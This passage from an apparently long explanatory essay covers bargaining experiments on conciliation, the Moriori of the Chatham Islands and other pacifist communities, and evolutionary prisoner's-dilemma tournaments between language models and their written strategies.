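Understanding the other side's case is another form of conciliation, and it had limited effects. In a study described in Deutsch's 1966 report, David Johnson had male high school and college students negotiate over a lawsuit. Some first had to present the other side's position as if it were their own. They came to know that position better than students who argued only their own case. Johnson expected this to help when the two positions were really compatible and to backfire when they were not. Among the most involved students,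 private attitudes followed this pattern, but the number of agreements did not.

### Concessions that a bargainer announces in advance

A concession made without explanation can look like weakness or a trick. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for avoiding this, called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. As a Macmillan psychology textbook describes it, one side first declares that the two sides share interests and that it intends to reduce tensions. It then makes one or more small conciliatory gestures while keeping its ability to retaliate. If the other side responds in kind, the first side can go further.

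The announcement makes the gesture's meaning clear to the other side. Keeping the gesture small limits the loss if the other side exploits it, and the ability to retaliate makes exploitation unprofitable. In Deutsch's game, a single cooperative move would earn 10 cents less than defecting, whatever the other player did. The side that made it could then stop, while the pacifist loses 10 cents in every round.

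GRIT differs from Tit for Tat mainly in how it begins. Two Tit for Tat players who are both defecting will keep defecting until one cooperates without the other having done so first, and GRIT is a way to do that at limited risk.

*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested the proposal in the laboratory with 96 people. Their simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either continued this way or announced and carried out a conciliatory plan that included some retaliation. In the last ten, both versions cooperated every time, so any difference in how people treated them then would have to come from the middle rounds. The experiment also varied whether people chose before, after or at the same time as the opponent. This matters because someone who moves second can see whether a promise has been kept before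 deciding whether to reciprocate.

An announcement of cooperation can be conditional or unconditional. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) gave 48 people a similar game in which the opponent sent one of two handwritten notes, or no note, after the tenth round. In one note, the opponent in effect offered to cooperate if the other person did. In the other, the opponent said it would cooperate and stated no condition. Unlike the unconditional note, the conditional one gives a selfish reader a reason to cooperate, but it can also sound like a threat.

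Promises seem to need some backing to have a lasting effect. In one experiment, people played against an opponent that began to send honest promises of cooperation partway through. People cooperated more at first if the opponent had earlier answered their penalties with equal penalties. The advantage soon faded, and the researchers suspected this was because the opponent kept cooperating even when people exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, so earlier retaliation was not clearly necessary.

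Santa Barbara (1972), a doctoral thesis, found similar evidence in pairs of real players. It looked at how pairs in several games behaved before they settled into lasting cooperation or lasting conflict. The pairs that reached a high level of cooperation had combined cooperative signals with firmness. Using real players avoids the artificiality of a scripted opponent, but these pairs may have managed to be firm and friendly because their members were already inclined to cooperate.

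### Small stakes and scripted opponents

Deutsch's 1966 report found that people cooperated less when they played for real money. In a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds, people playing for imaginary dollars cooperated about nine times, and people playing for real dollars about six times. The players with real money also lost more. The size of the real payoffs made little difference, since cooperation was about the same whether the basic payoffs were 5 cents or a dollar, and the somewhat higher rate at 1 cent could have been due to chance.

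The bargaining experiment in eight laboratories had the opposite result, with people cooperating more when they bargained for money than for points. A deadlock in bargaining leaves both sides without a deal, so real money gives each a stronger reason to settle. In the prisoner's dilemma, real money also increases the gain from defecting. Higher stakes may therefore protect a soft agent when both sides must agree to a deal, but expose it to exploitation when the other side can take something without its agreement.

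Scripted opponents probably make unconditional softness look more common than it is. Keiffer and Deutsch also had people play 30 rounds against each other. Across the six versions, these pairs cooperated about as much as people facing Tit for Tat, and in four versions they cooperated more than people facing the pacifist. Real players can become tougher when someone takes advantage of them, and their partners know this. Someone playing against a program that forgives everything can learn over the rounds that it won't retaliate.

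That makes the script a fairly good model of a software agent with fixed instructions, but a poor model of a generous person. Such an agent can also meet thousands of counterparts, who can share what they learn about it. People in the experiments had only 30 rounds to discover how far they could exploit the script.

Results also depend on who the counterpart is. In Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment, groups of three were somewhat quicker than individuals to exploit a cooperative opponent, though the difference could have been due to chance. In the eight laboratories, behaviour varied as much between American sites as between countries, so a soft bargainer's results at one university may be a poor guide to its results at another.

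## The Moriori and other peoples who renounced violence

The Moriori, the first people of the Chatham Islands, some 800 km east of mainland New Zealand, had outlawed killing centuries before two Māori tribes landed in 1835. They kept to this law when the newcomers began taking their land, and they lost most of their population. But the Moriori survived, and several other communities that renounced violence have prospered, so the Moriori's history doesn't prove, as people often claim, that a peaceful society can't survive next to a violent one.

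### Nunuku's law

Moriori give their own account of the law in the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020). Their ancestors reached the islands between about 1000 and 1400. According to tradition, killing and cannibalism later broke out between related groups, and a spiritual leader called Nunuku-whenua ordered them to stop and cursed anyone who disobeyed. People could still fight with wooden staffs as thick as his two thumbs, but only until someone drew blood.

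The law therefore limited fighting without abolishing it, and both sides could see when they had reached the limit. Moriori laid their old weapons on a sacred altar. In a ceremony for young men, a father took one down, handed it to his son, explained that it could kill, and had him put it back. Moriori ostracised people known to have broken the law, but the historical evidence suggests that most obeyed it.

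For centuries Moriori met only other Moriori, who had grown up with the same law. This is an extreme case of the assortment that protects doves in the hawk-dove game. The main penalty, ostracism, also depended on isolation, because it only threatens people who have to keep living among those who impose it.

The first known test of the Moriori renunciation of violence came in 1791, when a British ship reached the main island, which Moriori call Rēkohu. Tamakaroro, a Moriori man, died defending his fishing nets in a misunderstanding with the crew. Te Ara's *The British*, an article in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, reports that the elders thought Moriori were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting visitors peacefully. Sealers followed in the early 1800s, bringing new diseases and nearly wiping out the seals that Moriori used for food and winter clothing.

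### The invasion of 1835

Some of the sealing ships had Māori crew members, who took news of the islands back to the mainland. In late 1835 about 900 people from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, decided to settle on the islands. They had heard that the land was attractive and believed that Moriori would offer little resistance. Moriori nonviolence was thus known to people who meant to take advantage of it, and it seems to have helped them choose their target.

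They came on a British ship, the *Rodney*, in two voyages. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* dates the landings to 17 November and 5 December. Many arrived in poor health, and Moriori fed and nursed them. The newcomers then began to walk the land, their customary way of claiming it, and killed a few Moriori who resisted.

In early 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki, on the east coast, to decide what to do. Māui Solomon, a descendant who became a spokesman for the Moriori claims, writes that they debated for three days. The younger men wanted to fight and argued that Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with the gods. The council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources.

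When the participants went home, the newcomers attacked their villages. By some accounts, the newcomers thought the council had been preparing for war. If so, the decision to keep the peace couldn't have protected Moriori, because the newcomers didn't know about it. They might have attacked even if they had known, since they wanted the land and the offer gave them only a share of it.

Māori accounts from the 1870s put the number killed in 1835–36 at around 300, or about one-sixth of the population. A list that Moriori elders drew up in 1862 names 1,663 people who were alive in 1835, according to the Hokotehi Moriori Trust's *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018), but leaves out many children whose names nobody could remember. By the list's count, the invaders killed 226 of those named (118 men and 108 women), another 1,336 died later, and 101 were still alive in 1862.

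Most Moriori deaths came after the initial conquest, under slavery. The owners worked Moriori brutally, killed some of them, and forbade them to marry or have children. Moriori elders attributed many deaths to *kongenge*, or despair. European diseases also killed many Moriori, and epidemics in 1838 and 1840 killed Māori on the islands too.

| Date | Moriori population |
|---|---|
| Before European contact | At least 2,000 |
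| 1835 | At least 1,663 |
| 1848 | Fewer than 300 |
| 1861–62 | 160 or 101, depending on the record |
| 1901 | 31 on Rēkohu |

By the definition of exploitation used so far, Moriori were worse off for yielding only if fighting would have gone better, which is uncertain. They outnumbered the newcomers, many of whom were weak when they landed. But the newcomers had guns and recent experience of war, and Moriori had not fought a war for centuries. Still, defeat in battle could hardly have ended worse than yielding did, since about 94% of the people on the elders' list were dead by 1862, so even a small chance of winning might have justified resistance. But victory wouldn't have kept out disease, and nobody at the council could have known how many would die.

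The elders were trying to keep a covenant as well as survive, and a disposition like theirs can be right by its holders' own standards even if it disappears. Many Moriori today say that their ancestors kept their honour and their claim to the land by refusing to kill, and they reject being described as a conquered people.

### The protector that came late

Britain, a stronger power, knew of the danger from the start. In 1836 James Busby, the British Resident in New Zealand, warned the authorities in New South Wales that the expedition would probably end with the Moriori exterminated or enslaved. The authorities did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but sent no official to live there until 1855.

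Persuasion reduced the violence before the government did. Māori Anglican teachers arrived in 1841, and cannibalism and widespread killing ended soon afterwards, but slavery continued. In 1858 the resident magistrate got Māori to promise to free their slaves, but he had no police force and couldn't always enforce the law. Moriori wrote later that they were still slaves in practice. A new magistrate announced the end of slavery in 1863.

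The 1862 list was part of a 131-page petition to the governor, signed by 30 Moriori elders, which asked for their land and their freedom. Torea, who had argued for peace in 1836, signed it. The scribe, Hirawanu Tapu, had been about 11 at the time of the invasion.

In June 1870 the Native Land Court, which turned customary rights into legal titles, sat on the islands for eight days. Just under 100 Moriori lived there by then, and only about 20 Māori, because most Māori had gone back to Taranaki, their home region on the mainland, though some returned for the hearing. Moriori argued that they had kept their rights by living there for centuries and obeying their law of peace, which didn't recognise conquest as a way to gain land. The court gave particular weight to conquests before 1840 that were followed by occupation. It awarded 146,289 acres, or 97.3% of Rēkohu, to Māori, and 4,100 acres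 to Moriori.

The judgment made the invaders' gains permanent, although most of the invaders no longer lived there. A legal system can protect a peaceful party, but if its courts recognise conquest, it protects the conqueror.

The Waitangi Tribunal investigates the Crown's breaches of its 1840 treaty with Māori. In 2001 it instead found that Moriori had been entitled to at least half the land and called the awards "patently wrong", as Verdon reported in the New Zealand Herald. It also found that the Crown could have intervened against slavery, despite the distance. A few missionaries had ended slavery on the mainland by persuasion alone.

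The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* contains a Crown apology for these failures. The settlement included NZ$18 million and the transfer of eight sites, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the government's treaty settlements office.

Some of this history is still disputed. Te Tari Whakatau's *Deed of Settlement* (2026) summarises a separate settlement that Ngāti Mutunga signed on 17 August 2026, worth NZ$13 million before interest, plus NZ$5 million for cultural revival. In that account, their ancestors came seeking security after years of warfare, and gained customary rights by conquest, by walking the land and by living on it. Moriori had gone to court to stop the Crown from transferring land on the islands to Ngāti Mutunga. In *Lanauze v Attorney General* (2026), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand dismissed their appeals, mainly because courts do not interfere with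 what a government may put before Parliament. It did not decide which people hold the customary rights. Te Tari Whakatau's *Rēkohu Wharekauri Shared Redress* (2026) describes a further agreement, from September 2026, that provides for redress the two peoples will share.

### The myth of extinction

Tommy Solomon and other Moriori families have many living descendants, although many people believed that he was the last Moriori when he died in 1933. Those people regarded him as the last Moriori of unmixed ancestry. Te Tari Whakatau counted 872 adults and 860 children registered with the Hokotehi Moriori Trust before the settlement, and more people have registered since.

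Moriori and Māori share Polynesian ancestry, and Moriori developed their distinct culture on the Chatham Islands. But the 1916 and 1946 editions of the *School Journal*, a government publication for schoolchildren, described Moriori as an inferior race that had lived in New Zealand before Māori drove them out to the islands. The historian Michael King, whose *Moriori: A People Rediscovered* (1989) did much to correct this story, explained in Te Ara's *Tackling the Moriori myth* that it appealed partly because white settlers could feel justified in driving out Māori if Māori had done the same to an earlier people.

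The myth discouraged descendants from identifying as Moriori and made the population look smaller than it was. In *Moriori*, Solomon (2019) recalls his sadness and anger when he learned as a law clerk what had happened to his ancestors. The losses were still immense. By 1900 nobody used the Moriori language in daily life, and most Moriori now live away from the islands. But the people and their commitment to Nunuku's law survived. Moriori performed the weapons ceremony again in 2005, when they opened a new meeting house on Rēkohu.

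### Communities that fared differently

Other groups that gave up violence faced very different neighbours, and their histories help to show which circumstances mattered.

| Group | What threatened it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Quakers governing Pennsylvania, 1682–1756 | Frontier war from 1755 | Lost control of the assembly but survived |
| Christian Delaware at Gnadenhutten, 1782 | Pennsylvania militia | The militia killed 96 people |
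| Mennonites in Russia, from 1789 | Conscription, then civil war | Bandits and soldiers killed hundreds; tens of thousands emigrated |
| Hutterites in North America, from 1874 | Conscription and harassment | Grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950 |
| Amish in North America | Few violent threats | Grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024 |
| Semai of Malaysia | Slave raids into the early 1900s | Retreated into the hills; about 50,000 by 2010 |
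| Costa Rica, from 1948 | Invasions from Nicaragua in 1948 and 1955 | Still has no army |

The Quakers ran Pennsylvania for most of its first 70 years without a regular militia. William Penn's early treaties with the Delaware, the local Native American people, helped keep the peace, and the colony belonged to an empire that other powers had reason to fear. In the Walking Purchase of 1737, Penn's sons used a dubious deed to take a large area of Delaware land. After a French and Native American force defeated a British army in 1755, Delaware and Shawnee fighters attacked the frontier. The governor declared war on the Delaware in 1756, and several leading Quakers resigned from the assembly. Pacifists lost office because voters and officials wanted a government that would fight, but they kept their lives and their faith, so competition removed them from power without much exploitation.

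The victims at Gnadenhutten, in what is now Ohio, were Delaware and related people whom Moravian missionaries had converted to a pacifist Christianity. During the American Revolution they lived between the two sides, and each suspected them of helping the other. Britain's Native American allies forced them to leave in 1781. When some came back for their corn the next spring, Pennsylvania militiamen blamed them for raids that others had carried out. Their peacefulness didn't protect them because the militiamen didn't believe in it. The militiamen voted to kill them, and the next morning killed 96 people, 39 of them children.

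The Mennonites had a protector for much longer. Catherine the Great wanted farmers for newly conquered land, and in 1800 her successor, Paul I, confirmed the Mennonites' exemption from military service. After Russia introduced general conscription in 1874, about a third of them left for North America, while those who stayed could do forestry work instead of military service.

This protection disappeared with the Russian state. During the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, some Mennonites broke with their principles and formed armed self-defence units, with help from German troops. The units held off attackers for a time but collapsed in 1919. That autumn, fighters linked to the anarchist leader Nestor Makhno killed about 80 people in the village of Eichenfeld, and massacres followed elsewhere. Mennonites have argued ever since about whether the units saved lives or provoked revenge.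 The evidence doesn't settle the question, because the Mennonites' wealth and German connections already made them targets. Around 20,000 Mennonites moved to Canada in the 1920s.

The Hutterites, who hold property in common, also left Russia in the 1870s. During the First World War two young Hutterites died after harsh treatment in American military prisons, and most colonies moved to Canada. The Amish have moved within North America when land or local laws became a problem. Since 1900 they have doubled in number about every 20 years on average, because they have large families and most of their children stay in the church. They have spread much faster than their less pacifist neighbours, but they rely on the state's police and armies to protect them by force.

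The Semai fled from slave raiders into forested hills, where the raiders had trouble following them. Many escaped slavery this way, but raiders still took some of their children, and other people occupied the better land.

Costa Rica abolished its army on 1 December 1948, after a civil war, but it didn't renounce force altogether. It kept a police force, and its constitution allows it to raise an army for national defence. The Rio Treaty, under which American states promise to defend each other, came into force two days later. Within days, exiles invaded from Nicaragua, and Costa Rica appealed to the treaty's members, whose diplomatic pressure helped end the fighting. When another force invaded in 1955, the United States quickly sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a token price.

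### What separated survival from ruin

Having a protector seems to have made the most difference. The Amish, the Costa Ricans and the Mennonites before 1917 could rely on a stronger party that would use force for them or had a reason to prevent others from using it against them. This protection lasted only while the protector was able and willing to provide it. The Moriori had no protector in 1836. The Crown took responsibility for them in 1842 but did little for years.

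Being able to leave helped the Hutterites, Mennonites and Semai, who could give up their land and keep their community. The ocean protected the Moriori for centuries, but distance is a safeguard only until someone dangerous can cross it. When that happened, the Moriori could not leave, because their islands had no trees large enough for ocean-going canoes.

Being valuable to the stronger party is a less reliable protection. The Russian government wanted Mennonite farmers and gave them privileges to attract them. The invaders of the Chatham Islands also valued Moriori labour, but they could take it by force, and they didn't let their slaves have children. To be safe, a group needs to offer something the stronger party would lose by mistreating the group.

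Internal discipline kept these communities together, and it may explain why some of them lasted while other pacifist groups dissolved. The Moriori were exceptionally disciplined, but that didn't stop the invaders. It may even have made them safer to exploit, because attackers could be fairly sure that nobody would fight back. A conciliatory AI agent that never departs from its rules would have the same weakness unless its principal could withdraw from the deal or someone else enforced fair terms.

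### Whether one aggressor forces everyone to change

Andrew Schmookler drew a general argument from histories like these in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984). He imagined several tribes living within reach of one another. If all choose peace, they can have it. But if one becomes aggressive and wants to expand, its neighbours can submit and lose their way of life, fight and lose their lives and land, flee and leave their land to the aggressor, or defend themselves successfully by becoming more like it. In every case, the aggressor's way of life spreads. Selection for power can therefore shape a whole region even if nearly everyone in it would prefer peace.

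The Chatham Islands fit this argument in more than one way. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama had themselves fled wars on the mainland, and they then used the methods of war against people who lacked them. Costa Rica and the Amish fit less well. They live near states with powerful armies and have neither submitted to conquest nor built armies of their own, although Schmookler could reply that someone else's power protects them.

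The anthropologist Douglas Fry challenges the assumption that one aggressor eventually sets the rules everywhere. In *Beyond War* (2007) he describes "peace systems", groups of neighbouring societies that don't make war on each other. In one such system, in Brazil's upper Xingu basin, about ten peoples who speak several languages trade specialised goods, intermarry and attend each other's ceremonies. Others include the Iroquois Confederacy in North America and, more recently, the European Union.

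Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, compared 16 peace systems with 30 other societies. The societies in peace systems scored higher on features such as a shared identity, economic dependence on each other, and norms and rituals that discourage war. The comparison can't show whether these features led to peace or followed from it, because societies that stop fighting also find it easier to trade and intermarry.

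Peace systems show that neighbours can avoid the outcome of Schmookler's parable without one of them conquering the rest, but not that pacifists are safe from outsiders. In most cases, members renounced war with each other but kept the ability to fight outsiders. The Iroquois fought devastating wars against other peoples, and the Xingu peoples defended themselves against raiders. Schmookler's argument is therefore strongest where a new aggressor can arrive from outside the system, as happened to the Moriori in 1835. It is weaker among parties that keep dealing with each other and can jointly exclude a member that attacks.

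### Yielding and nonviolent resistance

People can refuse to use violence and still resist the other side's demands. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. Such resistance hurts the other side's interests, so it is more like the non-punitive strategy that did well in Deutsch's experiments than the pacifism that people exploited.

In the 1860s the Crown confiscated Taranaki land in which members of the Ngāti Mutunga tribe had interests. Many of them later supported the peaceful resistance movement at Parihaka, a settlement in Taranaki. Its people ploughed up land that settlers had occupied, pulled out surveyors' pegs, and kept sending new ploughmen as the police arrested the previous ones. In 1881 about 1,600 troops and volunteers invaded Parihaka, where children greeted them with songs and bread. The government arrested the leaders and broke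 up the settlement. The resistance had delayed and embarrassed the government but did not get the land back.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people. Many who would never join a guerrilla army can join a strike or boycott, and large movements are more likely to win over the soldiers, officials and businesses that a government depends on.

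That explanation also shows why nonviolent resistance might have failed in 1836. Such resistance works by withdrawing something the opponent needs. The invaders mainly needed the land, and could take it without Moriori cooperation. They did come to depend on slave labour, but a strike would have been extremely dangerous for people whom their masters could kill at will. Moriori also had no sympathetic public within reach. Their petitions worked much later, and only because the government they petitioned claimed to be bound by law.

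Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, down from about 65% in the 1990s. Only about 8% of violent campaigns had succeeded, and the relative advantage of nonviolence had grown. Recent nonviolent campaigns attracted a smaller share of the population at their peak and relied more on street protests than on strikes. Governments had also learned to divide and outlast them.

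Critics question which campaigns the researchers counted as nonviolent. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Kadivar and Ketchley point out that many supposedly nonviolent uprisings included riots, arson or attacks on police stations. They found that riots were associated with moves towards democracy in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004, so some of the success credited to nonviolence may belong to movements that also used unarmed violence. People may also choose peaceful methods more often against governments that are already weak, and historians may overlook small peaceful protests that failed early. The figures are reasonable evidence that unarmed resistance can compete with armed revolt, but they are little evidence about parties that don't resist at all.

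### Which societies leave a record

The cases here are not a random sample. A peaceful society that its neighbours destroyed before anyone wrote about it will not appear in any comparison, which makes pacifism look safer than it was. The Amish and Hutterites, whose records are excellent, mostly lived under governments that protected them. Communities that gave up pacifism under pressure also tend to drop out of lists of pacifist communities, although they are important evidence of selection against pacifism.

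The invasion of 1835 gets far more attention than the centuries in which Nunuku's law largely prevented killing, because disasters are more memorable than long uneventful periods. People who cite the invasion as a warning against renouncing violence rarely compare it with the many armed societies that fought and lost. The invaders, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, were experienced in war and still had to leave their own homeland.

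Even in the well-documented Moriori case, much of the detail comes from one survivor, Hirawanu Tapu, who wrote down the names of the dead in 1862, when about a hundred Moriori were left. If those hundred had died too, most of what is known about the invasion would come from what the invaders told the land court.

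## Language models in evolutionary tournaments

Researchers can rerun a contest between language models with one condition changed, and copy the agents that score well. This gives more direct evidence about selection than the history of the Chatham Islands, which nobody can rerun with a stronger protector or a less determined neighbour. However, the agents play only for points.

### Seven tournaments

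Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six of them began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten standard programs, such as Tit for Tat, one model from OpenAI and one from Google. In each of five phases, every agent played every other. Before each move, the language models received the rules, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after that round. Their prompt included an instruction to maximise their total score.

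After each phase, the number of copies of a strategy changed according to

next number = current number × (its score per move ÷ average score per move)².

Squaring makes selection stronger. A strategy that scores 20% above the average grows by 44%, and one that scores 20% below it shrinks by 36%. The simulation then rounds to whole agents, so a strategy with two copies normally needs to score about 12% above the average to gain a third.

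### When most matches end after one round

In the harshest tournament, each round had a 75% chance of being the last, so matches averaged 1.33 rounds. Tit for Tat makes cooperation worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, and here it was a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2%.

| Agents in phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
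|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight other programs | 16 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Tit for Tat died out at the same time as GPT-4o mini, while Suspicious Tit for Tat, which differs only in defecting in the first round, survived. GPT-4o mini was also ready to retaliate. On the few occasions when a match continued after an opponent had exploited it, it forgave only about one time in six. This gave neither of them much protection, because there was usually no next round in which to retaliate.

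The OpenAI model seems to have lost its place mainly because it did not exploit others the way Gemini did, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as brutally exploited. In the first phase, roughly three-quarters of its opponents opened by cooperating. In a one-round match, by not defecting, the model gave up 2 points against each of these opponents and only 1 point against each of the few hostile ones.

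Once only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat remained, nearly every move was a defection, and an agent could expect only about 1 point a round. Selection had favored agents that scored above the average, even as the average fell.

### Longer matches

When more rounds were still to come, the two models played more alike, and the cooperative one did at least as well as the other in two of three tournaments.

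| Tournament | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Its agents at the end | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Its agents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 87.6% | 3 | 85.2% | 2 |
| 25% chance of ending | 87.1% | 2 | 76.8% | 2 |
| 10%, with a random player added each phase | 87.3% | 2 | 84.4% | 3 |

In the first of these tournaments, GPT-4o mini grew from two agents to three. It averaged 2.803 points a move and Gemini averaged 2.793, so the extra agent reflects a very small difference in score. A program that estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was playing and chose the best reply grew far more than either model, from two agents to seven.

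When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, no strategy gained or lost an agent in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this a "sweet spot" for stability. Rounding may explain part of this stability, because a strategy with two agents would have kept both at any score from about 13% below the average to 12% above it. Even the program that chose its moves at random kept its two agents.

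A separate tournament of 20 agents added a model from a third company, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. It began with four copies each of Claude, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimating program and the random player, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 62.6% of the time in the round after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini. Claude finished with five agents, GPT-4o mini with three, and Gemini and the estimating program with six each.

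Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave at rates well above the roughly 26% that is safe in games of this length, so a partner that alternated between defecting and cooperating could have profited from either of them. But the other models rarely tried this. Even Gemini cooperated 92.5% of the time in this tournament, and the random player had died out by the fourth phase. An exploitable disposition can survive as long as no other player in the population tries to exploit it.

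Claude's lead over GPT-4o mini may exaggerate the difference in their scores. To keep the population at 20, the simulation removed any surplus agents from the lowest-scoring remaining strategy. When the random player died out, Claude, Gemini and the estimating program each gained an agent, and GPT-4o mini fell from five to three. It could have lost those two agents even if it scored only slightly below the other three.

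Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two agents may be luck. The collapse of the cooperators in the 75% tournament is more convincing, because we would expect it from the payoffs alone. But the models are old, and newer ones might adjust better to a short game.

### Strategies written in advance

A model that chooses each move separately may misread or lose track of the game's history. In their 2025 simulations, Willis and colleagues had models write whole strategies instead. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language. GPT-4o turned all of them into programs, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds.

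The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The first described the game directly. In the second, they disguised the game as a practical situation, such as a negotiation over trade rules, and then asked the model to adapt its approach to the game. In the third, they had the model criticise its first draft and rewrite it.

Most of the cooperative strategies were close to Tit for Tat. Against aggressive opponents, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in only 37% of rounds, so their results are evidence about conditional conciliation and have little bearing on agents that always concede. The neutral strategies behaved almost identically to the cooperative ones, which suggests that these models tend to write reciprocating strategies unless asked for aggressive ones.

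These are the average points per round for GPT-4o's strategies.

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, first draft | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative, first draft | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| Aggressive, after self-critique | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| Cooperative, after self-critique | 2.53 | 2.99 |

In the first drafts, aggressive strategies exploited cooperative ones. A cooperative strategy earned 1.55 against an aggressive opponent, while an aggressive strategy in its place would have earned 1.81. After self-critique, aggressive strategies no longer exploited cooperative ones. A cooperative strategy earned 2.53 against an aggressive opponent, slightly less than the opponent's 2.57 but more than the 2.20 an aggressive strategy would have earned in its place.

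To study selection, Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 12 agents. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match. After all the agents had played each other, the simulation copied one agent, favoring higher scorers, and removed another at random. This continued until only one attitude was left. If attitude made no difference, aggressive agents would take over in a third of the simulations that began with four agents of each attitude. They took over in 4% to 19%, depending on the model and the prompt.

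When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression would have won two-thirds of the time by chance. With GPT-4o's first drafts it won 66% of the time, because the aggressive agents and the cooperative agents, which reciprocated, both averaged 1.94 points a round. Each aggressive agent met seven other aggressive agents and four reciprocators, while each reciprocator met eight aggressive agents and three other reciprocators. The reciprocators did better when there were fewer than eight aggressive agents, because they met each other more often, and the aggressive agents did better when there were more. In the other five combinations of model and prompt, aggression won less often than expected by chance.

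Mistakes weakened the advantage of cooperation. When the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random, the rate of aggressive takeovers from an equal start rose to between 15% and 37%. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes can help hide deliberate defection, because a victim can't tell the two apart. Mistakes also set off retaliation between cooperative strategies. Claude's first drafts earned nearly 3 points a round against each other without mistakes, but about 2 with them.

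### Newer models and the effect of self-critique

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran 500 simulations for each condition instead of 100. The table shows how often aggression took over in runs with an equal start and no mistakes, alongside the 2025 results.

| Model | Direct prompt | Disguised prompt | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 13% | 19% |
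| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% |

The softer strategies kept their advantage with the new generation of models. From an equal start and without mistakes, aggression won less often than the 33% expected by chance in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. When two-thirds of the agents were aggressive at the start, aggression still won less than two-thirds of the time in every combination. Mistakes again helped aggression in every combination, and from an equal start they raised its win rate above 33% in three, all with Google models.

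Zúñiga Bolívar summarises the payoff gap in a single index:

index = average payoff of aggressive strategies ÷ average payoff of cooperative strategies.

With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.02, 1.08 and 1.07 points a round against aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents respectively. Its cooperative strategies earned 1.07, 3.00 and 2.90. With the three kinds of opponent weighted equally, the averages are 1.06 for aggression and 2.32 for cooperation. The index is the ratio of these averages, about 0.45, so aggression earned less than half as much as cooperation.

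Self-critique raised the index for all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 0.61 to 0.91, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.81 to 0.93. Willis and colleagues found the same effect in 2025 and considered it dangerous because a technique people use to get better answers also makes aggression more viable.

That concern needs some qualification, because the aggressive strategies improved largely by becoming less aggressive. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored higher after self-critique because they cooperated more, which also raised their opponents' payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scored 1.00 against each other before self-critique, the payoff for constant mutual defection, and 2.43 afterwards. When such a strategy takes over, the population is much better off than if constant defectors had won. The strategies that spread in these cases look more like reciprocators that occasionally defect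 without provocation than like consistent aggressors.

The index also leaves out how well a cooperative agent does against aggressive ones, which matters for selection. This explains why, with the disguised prompt, aggression took over the population twice as often with Gemini 2.5 Flash as with GPT-5.4 Mini, although their indexes are almost the same (0.82 and 0.83). With Gemini's strategies, a cooperative agent earned 0.99 against an aggressive opponent, less than the 1.29 an aggressive agent would have earned. With GPT's strategies, it earned 2.39, more than the 1.98 an aggressive agent would have earned. When the population started with eight aggressive agents, aggression won 65% of the time with Gemini's strategies and 46% with GPT's.

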